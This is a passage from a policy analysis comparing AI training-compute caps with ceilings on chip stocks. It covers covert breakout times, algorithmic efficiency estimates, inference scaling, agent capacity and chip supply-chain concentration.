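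Each side has a point about a different part of the problem. Dismantling makes open breakout very slow, and Kokotajlo doesn't dispute that in his reply, but dismantling does much less about chips hidden before the search began. At the worked case's speed and utilisation, 100,000 hidden chips could complete about 12 runs the size of Grok 4's in five years, so wear alone would not stop the project. With 10,000 chips, it could complete only one. The case for dismantling therefore depends heavily on how thorough the first search is, and on whether spies would catch what it missed.

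Forethought leans towards a less drastic policy that bans new compute and chip factories but leaves existing data centres alone. AI would then improve slowly through better software. Forethought argues that governments could easily allow more chips later if this went badly, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable existing ones. It concedes that software improvements leak to covert projects more easily than hardware does, and that larger models with readable reasoning may be safer than smaller ones without it.

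### How long a covert project would take

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a government using the 1.5% of chips missed by inspectors would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This forecast covers the years of research needed to reach superintelligence, most of which consists of experiments, whereas the earlier estimate was that those chips could complete a single run of 10^26 FLOP in as little as ten days.

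In the scenario, a covert project would need over ten years to do what an open race would finish in about one, because compute drives research and the covert team has very little. In the branch where the team has 500,000 H100-equivalents, legitimate developers use around 100 million for research, or 200 times as many. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of compute. On that assumption, the covert team would need about 14 years to match one year of the legitimate developers' progress.

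This fits the forecast, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. A covert team does not have to match the whole world's research. It would need about six years to match a single leading company that had a fifth of the research compute. If tenfold more compute made research five times faster, as the plan's forecasters estimate for an intelligence explosion, matching the world would take about 40 years and matching the company about 13. These calculations leave out published or stolen algorithms, which would shorten the time. The forecasters had different intuitions about covert projects and describe their uncertainty as substantial. "Several years to several decades" may be a fairer summary than "more than a decade".

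### Time to detect, decide and respond

For an agreement to hold, other countries must be able to stop a violator, or cancel out its advantage, before it succeeds. This gives a simple condition:

breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to respond

All the times are counted from the violator's decision to break out, so any time that passes before detection leaves less time to respond. In an open breakout, detection takes almost no time. In the worked case with two million chips, training would end after 37 days, and governments would have to agree on a response and carry it out within that time. Sanctions would probably be too slow. With 100,000 hidden chips, training would end after 175 days, but if detection took four months, less than two months would remain.

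The response needed depends on the agreement. If the aim is to prevent a dangerous model from existing at all, the run must be stopped. In Gan's model, the other country responds by restarting its own programme, so it has to detect the violation and restart before the follower catches up. Monitoring that takes 10 months to detect cheating is adequate at the start, when catching up takes 12 months, but too slow a year later, when catching up takes 8.6 months.

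Faster monitoring costs money, and Gan calculates when the cost exceeds what the countries gain from cooperating. In the main example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while a two-month delay in responding shortens it to 11 months. Deterrence in this model requires only a 32% chance of catching a violator in time, because cheating brings a limited gain. A government that feared extinction would hardly accept a 68% chance that an attempted breakout would succeed.

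*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that enforce the rules themselves and report violations almost immediately. A violator might then have only hours to gain a decisive advantage before others responded. But if it had secretly prepared a way around the restrictions, it would keep its lead while its rivals removed the restrictions from their own chips, which might take longer. A ceiling on chips can lengthen breakout time by months or years without these built-in controls. Under a training cap alone, governments would have to detect a violation, decide what to do and respond within weeks, and they would have less time each year as the stock of chips grew.

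## What algorithmic progress does to each limit

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so breakout gets faster even if a violator never gains another chip. This progress also lets a compliant developer build better models each year under an unchanged limit.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine the number of operations and the quality of the methods in a single measure:

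effective compute = training compute (FLOP) × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is measured relative to the methods of some starting date. If developers learn to reach the same capability with a third of the FLOP, efficiency has tripled, and a run of 10^24 FLOP has the effective compute of a 3 × 10^24 FLOP run with the old methods. Algorithmic progress in this sense includes better training data, which accounts for much of the gain. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the FLOP in notable frontier runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, while effective compute from pre-training has grown more than tenfold a year.

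A per-run training cap would stop the growth in FLOP per run but not in efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, a run at a cap of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^24 × 3^t after t years. After about 2.1 years, it matches what initially took 10^25 FLOP, and after about 4.2 years, what initially took 10^26. A run as effective as Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would become legal after 5.7 years.

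### How fast efficiency is rising

The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of 231 language models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 estimate, which it gives as two- to sixfold a year.

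Later estimates use newer models and other methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score. To separate the effects of compute and better methods, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Two families implied gains of four- to fivefold a year and the newest implied twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain the difference. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) based its estimate on the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute that any model needed to reach each capability level between 2023 and 2025.

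Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study and the benchmark study, reviewed this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess was tenfold a year. The lowest estimate comes from a controlled experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), for which Patel and Han trained small models using each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025.

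| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Years until a 10^24 run matches today's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | 10 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | 3× | 1.5–64× | 4.2 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–40× | 3.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 2 |
| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× | 1.5 |

The ranges are not directly comparable, because the narrow one at the top covers only the noise in that experiment. The experiment left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and its largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of a 10^24 FLOP cap. The other estimates depend on a small number of models whose training compute outsiders can only guess. Still, most of them are above threefold, so a treaty that assumed threefold progress would probably weaken sooner than planned.

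MIRI's high figure applies to catching up with capabilities that other models already have. Distilling a larger model into a smaller one helps developers catch up, but Epoch AI points out that it doesn't take them beyond the larger model's capabilities. Developers under a cap could therefore approach the level of existing frontier models much faster than they could pass it.

### The same erosion under a ceiling on chips

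A limit on the stock of hardware erodes by the same factor, because more efficient algorithms let the permitted chips do more. If efficiency triples each year, then after three years 100,000 H100-equivalents could train models that would have taken 2.7 million at the start. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms also make running models about three times as efficient each year, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips could serve 27 times as many users after three years, or run 27 times as many AI research assistants.

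Algorithmic progress also makes undeclared chips more dangerous. To rule out a secret run of 10^24 FLOP within a month, inspectors can miss no more than about 1,000 H100-equivalents. To rule out an equally capable model three years later, they could miss only 37, or about half of a modern rack. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring has to expand over time or start out broad.

### Whether scarce chips slow the research itself

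Supporters of hardware limits can reply that algorithms don't improve by themselves. Researchers test ideas on chips, so a ceiling might slow the progress that erodes it. Whitfill and colleagues put this into a simple equation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises, and λ reflects how much additional experiments help. While E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of efficiency. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, which slow towards 2030, the model predicts that AI agents able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability will arrive seven years later than on the current trend.

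A strict ceiling would go further, because E would stop growing. Suppose efficiency is tripling each year when the ceiling takes effect, and β is 1. Efficiency then rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant factor. A tenfold gain takes about eight years instead of two, and the gain over five years is 6.5-fold instead of 243-fold. If β is 0.5, the tenfold gain takes about four years. These figures are better read as a measure of what is at stake than as a forecast, because the model assumes that only compute limits research.

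A per-run cap would have much less of this effect, because it leaves most experiments legal and lets the supply of chips for them keep growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments made up 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with similar proportions at Chinese companies. Under a ceiling on chips, a developer could expand its experiments only by taking chips from final runs or customers.

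### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, rebuilt older training methods and compared them with modern ones. Most of the individual changes they tested improved efficiency less than twofold, and the combined benefit of the changes since 2017 was about the same for training runs of every size. Two other changes became more valuable as runs grew. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. They extrapolate that these two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023.

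On this account, much algorithmic progress comes from a few old ideas that yield larger gains at larger scale, rather than from a stream of new ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. This would help both kinds of limit, because runs under a fixed cap also stop growing. But their experiments were more than 10,000 times smaller than the runs they extrapolate to, and they did not test improvements in data. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, better data improved efficiency twelvefold over six years, while better model design improved it only 3.7-fold. Better data may depend less on chips, since companies can pay experts to write it.

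There is also evidence that chips matter little for discovering new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. Either a limit of eight H100s or a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in just over a day.

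Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that closed companies kept secret. It also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. But researchers short of chips would probably use them more carefully than the counted research required. The compute used for the more demanding innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if that trend continued, the typical one would use 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A ceiling might therefore slow discovery more in future than it would have in the past.

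The two studies are easier to reconcile if we separate finding a method from benefiting from it. The Transformer took little compute to invent. Epoch AI notes that in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues it was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, which takes an H100 a few seconds. Most of the benefit came later, from much larger runs. A tight limit on chips would probably delay those runs by years, but it would not stop a small team from having the idea.

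### When AI does the research

AI agents could weaken the case for a ceiling if they replace experiments with better thinking. Whitfill and Wu looked for evidence of this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and got opposite answers from two models. In one, research labour and compute were good substitutes, so AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, additional labour achieved almost nothing without additional chips. Developers would have less need for huge experiments under a low training cap, because a developer barred from training above 10^24 FLOP has no reason to check whether a method works at 10^26.

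Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute. A strict ceiling on chips would create much the same conditions, so their answer is a useful test of whether one could hold. Three effects have to multiply to more than one:

(gain in efficiency from more research effort) × (gain in research effort from better models) × (gain in model capability from better efficiency) > 1

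Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. If their combined value is below one, progress under fixed inputs continues but slows. With current data, the condition holds if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and it is rising. So a ceiling would still slow progress today, but perhaps not for much longer.

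OpenAI's code shows early signs of this trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex project completed very-high-effort work rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to mid-2026. The same page describes work by Phil Trammell suggesting that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results could hold back even millions of AI researchers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that data shortages will slow such an acceleration but not stop it.

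### A cheap new paradigm

All of these estimates describe progress within today's approach to AI. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that this progress has been much slower than the usual figures suggest. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm, excluding the Transformer itself, have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes most of the remaining reported gains to data, adjustments for particular hardware and double counting.

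That would help any limit on compute, but Byrnes also expects a different kind of AI to replace language models. It would not rely on training data for its capabilities and would need very little compute to reach human level. If he is right, neither a cap at 10^24 FLOP nor a ceiling on chips would prevent it. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and nobody has shown that such a system is possible. The Transformer is a mixed precedent, since either limit would have restricted the scaling that made it powerful.

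### Thresholds that fall on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to lower the cap as efficiency rises. If efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and to 10^22 after about 4.2 years. Scher and colleagues already use 10^22 FLOP as a second threshold, above which training would require approval and monitoring. They would let governments change both limits later.

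A schedule for lowering the cap works only if it assumes roughly the right rate of algorithmic progress. If the cap falls threefold a year but efficiency rises tenfold, the effective limit more than triples each year. If efficiency rises only 1.57-fold, the effective limit shrinks by almost half each year, and developers lose permitted uses for no gain in safety. A falling cap can also prevent maintenance of existing models. Under a cumulative rule, a model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP could receive no further training once the cap fell to 3.3 × 10^23, unless the treaty exempted existing models.

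The same remedy would be far more expensive for a ceiling on chips, because lowering the ceiling threefold every year would require owners to destroy or surrender two-thirds of their chips each time. Lowering a cap on training runs only requires changing one number.

A falling cap also gets closer to the amount of computation that ordinary computers can do. Suppose a home computer with a good gaming card runs at a tenth of an H100's speed. At the utilisation used in earlier examples, it performs about 1.3 × 10^21 operations in a year. The table shows how long a falling cap would take to reach that level, at which one such machine could break it within a year.

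| Yearly efficiency gain | Cap starting at 10^24 FLOP | Cap starting at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 15 years | 25 years |
| 3× | 6 years | 10 years |
| 10× | 3 years | 5 years |

These dates are probably too early for a single machine, because one gaming card has little memory and some efficiency gains appear only in large runs. Faster home computers or pooled cards would make them earlier. Training costs have already fallen sharply since GPT-2. According to figures Byrnes cites, OpenAI trained it in 2019 on 32 Google chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. A recent program called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, for $73. Cheaper hardware accounts for perhaps a factor of six in that 600-fold saving.

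Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively and consider it morally undesirable to try. A schedule can therefore limit capabilities for some years, but not indefinitely.

### Thresholds tied to measured capability

Governments could avoid guessing the rate by testing what developers achieve. If models trained at the cap came too close to a dangerous level of capability, the cap would fall. The benchmark method of Ho and colleagues shows how this might work. They model capability as

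capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

where k measures the benefit of more compute and b the quality of the methods. A treaty body could estimate b from the latest models and solve for the number of FLOP that keeps capability below a chosen level. The result depends heavily on k, which is why the three Llama families implied such different rates. One family would call for cutting the cap fourfold each year and another for cutting it twentyfold.

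The method can also miss real changes of pace or report false ones. In simulations with moderately noisy data, it detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But when nothing had changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. That false alarm rate may be acceptable for triggering an investigation, but not for an automatic cut that could close down a company's projects.

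Developers would also have a reason to make their models look weak, because under a capability-linked cap a high score would reduce the compute they could use. Today they tune models to score well on benchmarks. Testing takes place after training, when the model already exists and someone may have copied its weights. A safety margin would help, but a breakthrough could push a model past it in one run.

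Capping effective compute directly would not avoid these problems, because efficiency can only be measured relative to a reference method. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs and nothing compared with standard Transformers. A treaty would have to name a reference method, and its parties would have reason to argue over which one.

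### Restrictions on research

The remaining option is to use the law to slow the discovery of better methods. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances frontier AI or undermines verification, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue that capability depends on both compute and algorithms, so if only one is limited, capability can still grow through the other. Steady algorithmic progress would eventually make consumer computers sufficient for dangerous AI. A single breakthrough could also bring years' worth of normal progress with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Other approaches to AI might not need large amounts of compute.

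For enforcement, they rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes the task more manageable. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research. This seems workable for large projects, but much less so for a few people testing ideas on small models, who are the people to worry about if Byrnes is right. The small number of skilled people will also help less as AI agents take over more of the work.

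The AI Futures Project takes almost the opposite approach to secrecy. Its Plan A would make all AI research public, so that governments could see what developers were doing and enforce limits on it. Companies would also have less reason to race for discoveries that they could not keep to themselves. But a covert project would also receive every published improvement, which would raise the effective compute of its hidden chips. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress by steering developers towards larger runs instead of new methods. A variant called Plan A* would let research continue and rely mainly on scarce compute to slow it.

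Even that milder steering has been criticized, and the objection applies more strongly to a ban. One critic imagined a company publishing a dataset meant to make its AI more pleasant to use. Academics then notice that the model also seems more intelligent, though the standard benchmarks don't show it. A regulator would have to decide whether this was product design or forbidden research, and would face many such cases at once. A strict regulator would block ordinary improvements in how people use AI, while a lenient one would let capability research continue as product design. Barnett, who considers compute caps insufficient by themselves, also accepts that slowing algorithmic progress would delay AI's benefits along with its risks.

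## Limits when capability comes from inference

Besides improving their algorithms, developers can get more capability from a finished model by using more compute to run it, which a training cap does not count. This has become a major source of progress since September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, its first "reasoning" model. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. That speed-up began a few months before o1, so reasoning models can't have caused all of it. Some of the gain comes from reinforcement learning, which would count towards a cap because it is training.

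### Four uses of compute after pre-training

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. A per-run training cap would cover the reinforcement learning that taught o1 to reason at length, but not the reasoning it does when answering. A ceiling on chips would limit the total reasoning available to all users, but it would hardly affect the length of any one answer, because a single answer needs so few chips.

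Developers can also have a model attempt the same problem many times and select the best result. With 64 attempts per problem and a majority vote, o1's AIME score rose to 83%, and with 1,000 attempts ranked by a scoring program it reached 93%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, but needed about 172 times as much compute to reach 87.5%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. A training cap doesn't limit repeated attempts, and a chip ceiling limits them only if someone runs them on a great many problems.

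Teams of agents divide a task among copies of a model or compare the copies' answers. In July 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 38.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 44.4% when several agents ran in parallel. Larger teams matter more because they can do more work than because they can answer harder questions. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. A training cap does not restrict this growth, while a ceiling on chips limits how many agents can run at once.

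Developers can use a model's outputs to train its successor. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) describes a cycle in which a developer uses extra inference to improve a model's answers, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the extra inference, and then repeats both steps. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. After 40 days of training, its rating was 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055, about the level of a professional, when it played without searching. Ord is unsure whether the cycle would work as well for language models, and noted in 2025 that no developer had yet made it work.

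A training cap covers this cycle only if it is cumulative and also counts the compute used to generate data. A chip ceiling would slow the cycle, since generating data takes chips, but some of the data is a by-product of ordinary business. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, and their example has a separate category for customer inference that feeds back into training.

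### How much compute goes to inference

In Epoch AI's spending estimates, OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers, while the three other companies put more into research.

| Company | Period | Research and training compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
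| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from documents they published when they went public. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports of its internal projections.

The last column understates inference, because much of what companies call research is running models. Dean and Larsen's category of internal inference includes evaluations, in-house coding agents and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training.

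Companies can move chips between training and inference within hours. Anthropic schedules training around its customers' peak hours to save money, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). If a cap banned the largest training runs, a company could switch its chips to running agents the same day.

### Ord's argument against training thresholds

Ord's argument concerns the reporting thresholds in laws such as the EU's AI Act, but it also applies to caps. It has four steps:

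1. Regulators use training compute as a stand-in for capability, because models trained with more compute have usually been more capable.
2. Inference can substitute for training. Ten times as much inference on a task can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute.
3. Developers can make this trade several times over. With 10,000 times the inference, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27.
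4. Training thresholds don't count that inference, so a model below the threshold can match models above it.

A 10,000-fold increase in inference compute is four tenfold steps. If each step is equivalent to 3 to 10 times as much training compute, all four are equivalent to between 81 and 10,000 times as much, a range that includes Ord's thousandfold gain. But the estimate of 3 to 10 times comes from Epoch AI research published in 2023, before reasoning models existed, and the ratio may be quite different now.

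The third step is the most doubtful. Ord accepts that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and that it takes substantial research to go further. A simple model of repeated attempts shows why training still matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it within 100 attempts. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts give it only a 1% chance. Inference therefore helps most with problems that the model can already almost solve. Someone also has to recognise the right answer, which is much easier in mathematics and programming than in most other work.

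Ord adds that larger models benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones that took a lot of compute to train. This is a good defence of a reporting threshold, which is meant to pick out the most capable models, but a weaker defence of a cap. A cap prohibits training the larger models, so its effectiveness depends on whether the permitted ones can reach a dangerous level with enough inference.

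Another reply is that inference on this scale is expensive and hard to hide. If every task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. That would limit widespread use, but it would not prevent heavy use on a few important questions. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can generate about 400,000 tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. At 35 tokens per second each, about the slowest speed that users find acceptable, one rack can run about 11,400 copies at once.

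Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens, so a 10,000-token answer costs four cents. Ten thousand attempts at the same question would cost $400, and one rack could finish them in about five minutes. Answering a million questions this way would cost $400 million and occupy 100 racks for a month. Those racks would draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for satellites to detect them reliably if they were all in one building. But Ord points out that inference, unlike training, is easy to spread over many sites. The reply therefore works against a company that wants to run its whole business this way, but not against someone with one question about a biological weapon.

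Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon training thresholds. One proposed fix is a second, lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference, though this would complicate the rules. Another is to test what a model can do with a large inference budget, and the code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers to take inference into account. For a cap, the simplest fix is a safety margin. On Ord's figures, a government that wanted to prevent the performance of a 10^27 FLOP model would have to cap training at 10^24 FLOP.

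### One model and two sizes of chip stock

A ceiling on chips limits the number of copies a developer can run more than a cap on training does. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP, and a developer has 100,000 H100-equivalents in GB200 racks. It trains a model the size of Kimi K2.6 on 4.7 trillion tokens. The model uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the formula given earlier, training takes 6 × 32 billion × 4.7 trillion, or about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the cap. At the usual speed and utilisation, training would finish in about six hours, and all the chips would then be free to run the model.

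The number of parallel copies, N, is

N = racks × (tokens per second per rack ÷ tokens per second per copy)

Each GB200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the stock fills 555 racks. With short requests, N is 555 × 400,000 ÷ 35, or about 6.3 million. Agents usually need to process much longer inputs, which slows them down. Epoch AI estimates that the newest Nvidia chips could together generate 20 billion tokens per second for requests of 8,000 input tokens, 6 billion for the 25,000 typical of coding agents, and 500 million for 128,000. The table applies the same proportions to the example.

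| Limits in force | Copies with short requests | Copies as typical coding agents | Copies in very long sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents, cap of 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 million | 1.9 million | 160,000 |
| Half the chips, same cap | 3.2 million | 950,000 | 80,000 |
| Same chips, cap halved after training | 6.3 million | 1.9 million | 160,000 |

Halving the stock of chips halves the number of copies of a model that can run. A lower cap on training runs has no effect on existing models, and it might even increase the number of copies of the next model, because developers would probably train a smaller one that needs less compute to run.

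Running the copies on the full stock would also take about 10^25 operations a day, roughly ten times the training cap, and none of these operations would count toward the cap. This estimate is for the short-request case, in which the model reads eight tokens for every one it writes. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter.

### How a fixed stock can run more agents

The ceiling limits N less tightly than the table suggests, partly because H100-equivalents leave out memory speed and interconnect. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) includes both and finds that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The number of agents per H100-equivalent therefore rose about 1.8-fold. If that rate continued and owners could swap old chips for new ones within their quota, then after about 15 months a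 country that had halved its stock could run as many agents as it did before the cut. A quota based on inference performance would close this gap, although the right conversion would depend on the model and the length of the requests.

Owners can also switch to a more efficient model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33–171 million frontier agents at once. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is at least 11 times as many, so switching would more than make up for halving the stock of hardware where the more efficient model is good enough for the job.

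The dangerous use may also need only a small part of the chip stock. Dean forecast in 2025 that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using just 6% of its compute. The forecast assumes major gains in efficiency and mostly specialised inference chips, so the percentage could easily be wrong. If it were right, a company that lost half its chips could still run all million copies on 12% of what remained, and a ceiling would have to remove about 94% of the company's compute before it reduced the number of copies.

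### What a ceiling cannot distinguish

A ceiling on chips restricts inference without anyone having to check what the chips are doing, but it doesn't distinguish between uses. Agents that help design the next model and agents that process insurance claims use the same hardware, and the owner decides which of them to cut.

Suppose the developer in the example uses 6% of its 1.9 million coding agents for AI research and sells the services of the rest. If a government halved the developer's stock of chips, the developer could keep all of its research agents running and cut the number serving customers by 53%. It would have good reason to do so, because research determines whether it keeps up with its rivals. A government that halved the stock to slow AI research might therefore mostly reduce customers' use.

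Customers would notice if inference were limited. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, and the capacity to supply them only 3.4-fold. Agents account for most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people. These totals exaggerate how much new work agents do, since agents mostly reread text they have already processed. A government could not identify dangerous agents from token counts, even precise ones.

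Separating useful from dangerous inference requires some knowledge of what the chips are doing. A compute allocation limit would use that knowledge to restrict the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests controlling access to models directly, with rules on which queries may run, on what scale and for whom. The proposal is meant to supplement American export controls. It relies on cloud companies to enforce the rules, so it would not cover someone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips.

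### Models that are already dangerous

Both kinds of limit are weakest when a dangerous model exists before they take effect. Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge this weakness in their draft treaty, which concentrates on training. If a trained model could cause a catastrophe through inference, they write, governments would have to control inference as well. They say the same of a model that could do much of the work of AI research, since it could find more efficient algorithms that offset hardware restrictions. They expect controls on inference to be more invasive than controls on training, which is one of their main reasons for wanting to stop early.

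A training cap would do nothing about such a model except prevent large upgrades. The effect of a ceiling on chips depends on how many copies of the model the harm requires. Automating a large part of AI research might take hundreds of thousands, so a very low ceiling would help there, but other kinds of harm take few. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. That is a strict limit for training, but at the efficiency assumed in the example, 16 H100-equivalents could still run about 300 coding agents.

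Computer hacking is already a mild case. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users. Neither kind of limit would have prevented this, because the model was already trained and cheap to run. Epoch AI's polls in June and September 2026 showed no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced cyber incidents, though the second poll came too early to reflect the Firefox result.

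While a model's weights are still secret, governments could require the developer to withdraw the model or restrict who may use it, and could guard the weights against theft. Ord thinks theft becomes somewhat less attractive when good performance needs a lot of inference, because the thief still has to pay for the chips. That deters a company that wants to offer the stolen model to millions of customers, but not someone who needs only a few answers.

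Inspectors would also need different tools. Bandwidth limits and power meters rely on the difference between training and inference, so they would not reveal which model a data centre was running. Memory wipes would be more useful, because inspectors could leave the dangerous model off the list of models that operators may reload after a wipe. But if the weights were already public, anyone with an undeclared rack could keep using the model. A government could then do little except look for the rack and strengthen its defences against whatever the model made possible.

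## How much each limit depends on a concentrated chip industry

Governments can count and restrict AI chips largely because so few companies can make them. Sastry and colleagues list this concentration among the properties that make compute governable. They also warn that controls give countries a reason to build their own supply chains, which China is now doing. How much a second supply chain would matter depends on the limit, because each relies on concentration in a different way.

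### Where each limit takes hold

The most precise lithography machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The previous generation, immersion DUV, focuses deep ultraviolet light through water and must print the finest patterns in several passes.

The Dutch company ASML makes every commercial EUV machine and had 98.7% of the immersion DUV market in 2024, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The fabrication and memory shares in the table come from If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers and includes a draft treaty. The site's figures are undated, and its claim that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips probably overstates the company's lead today, since Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026.

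| Stage | Main companies | Limit that takes hold here |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML: all EUV, 98.7% of immersion DUV | Production cap, with a delay of years |
| Fabrication of the most advanced dies | TSMC in Taiwan: about 90% | Production cap |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron: nearly all | Production cap |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, for Nvidia's chips | Production cap |
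| Design and sale | Nvidia: about half of all HBM purchases | Ceiling on chips held |
| Installation | Many cloud companies and data-centre owners | Facility limit |
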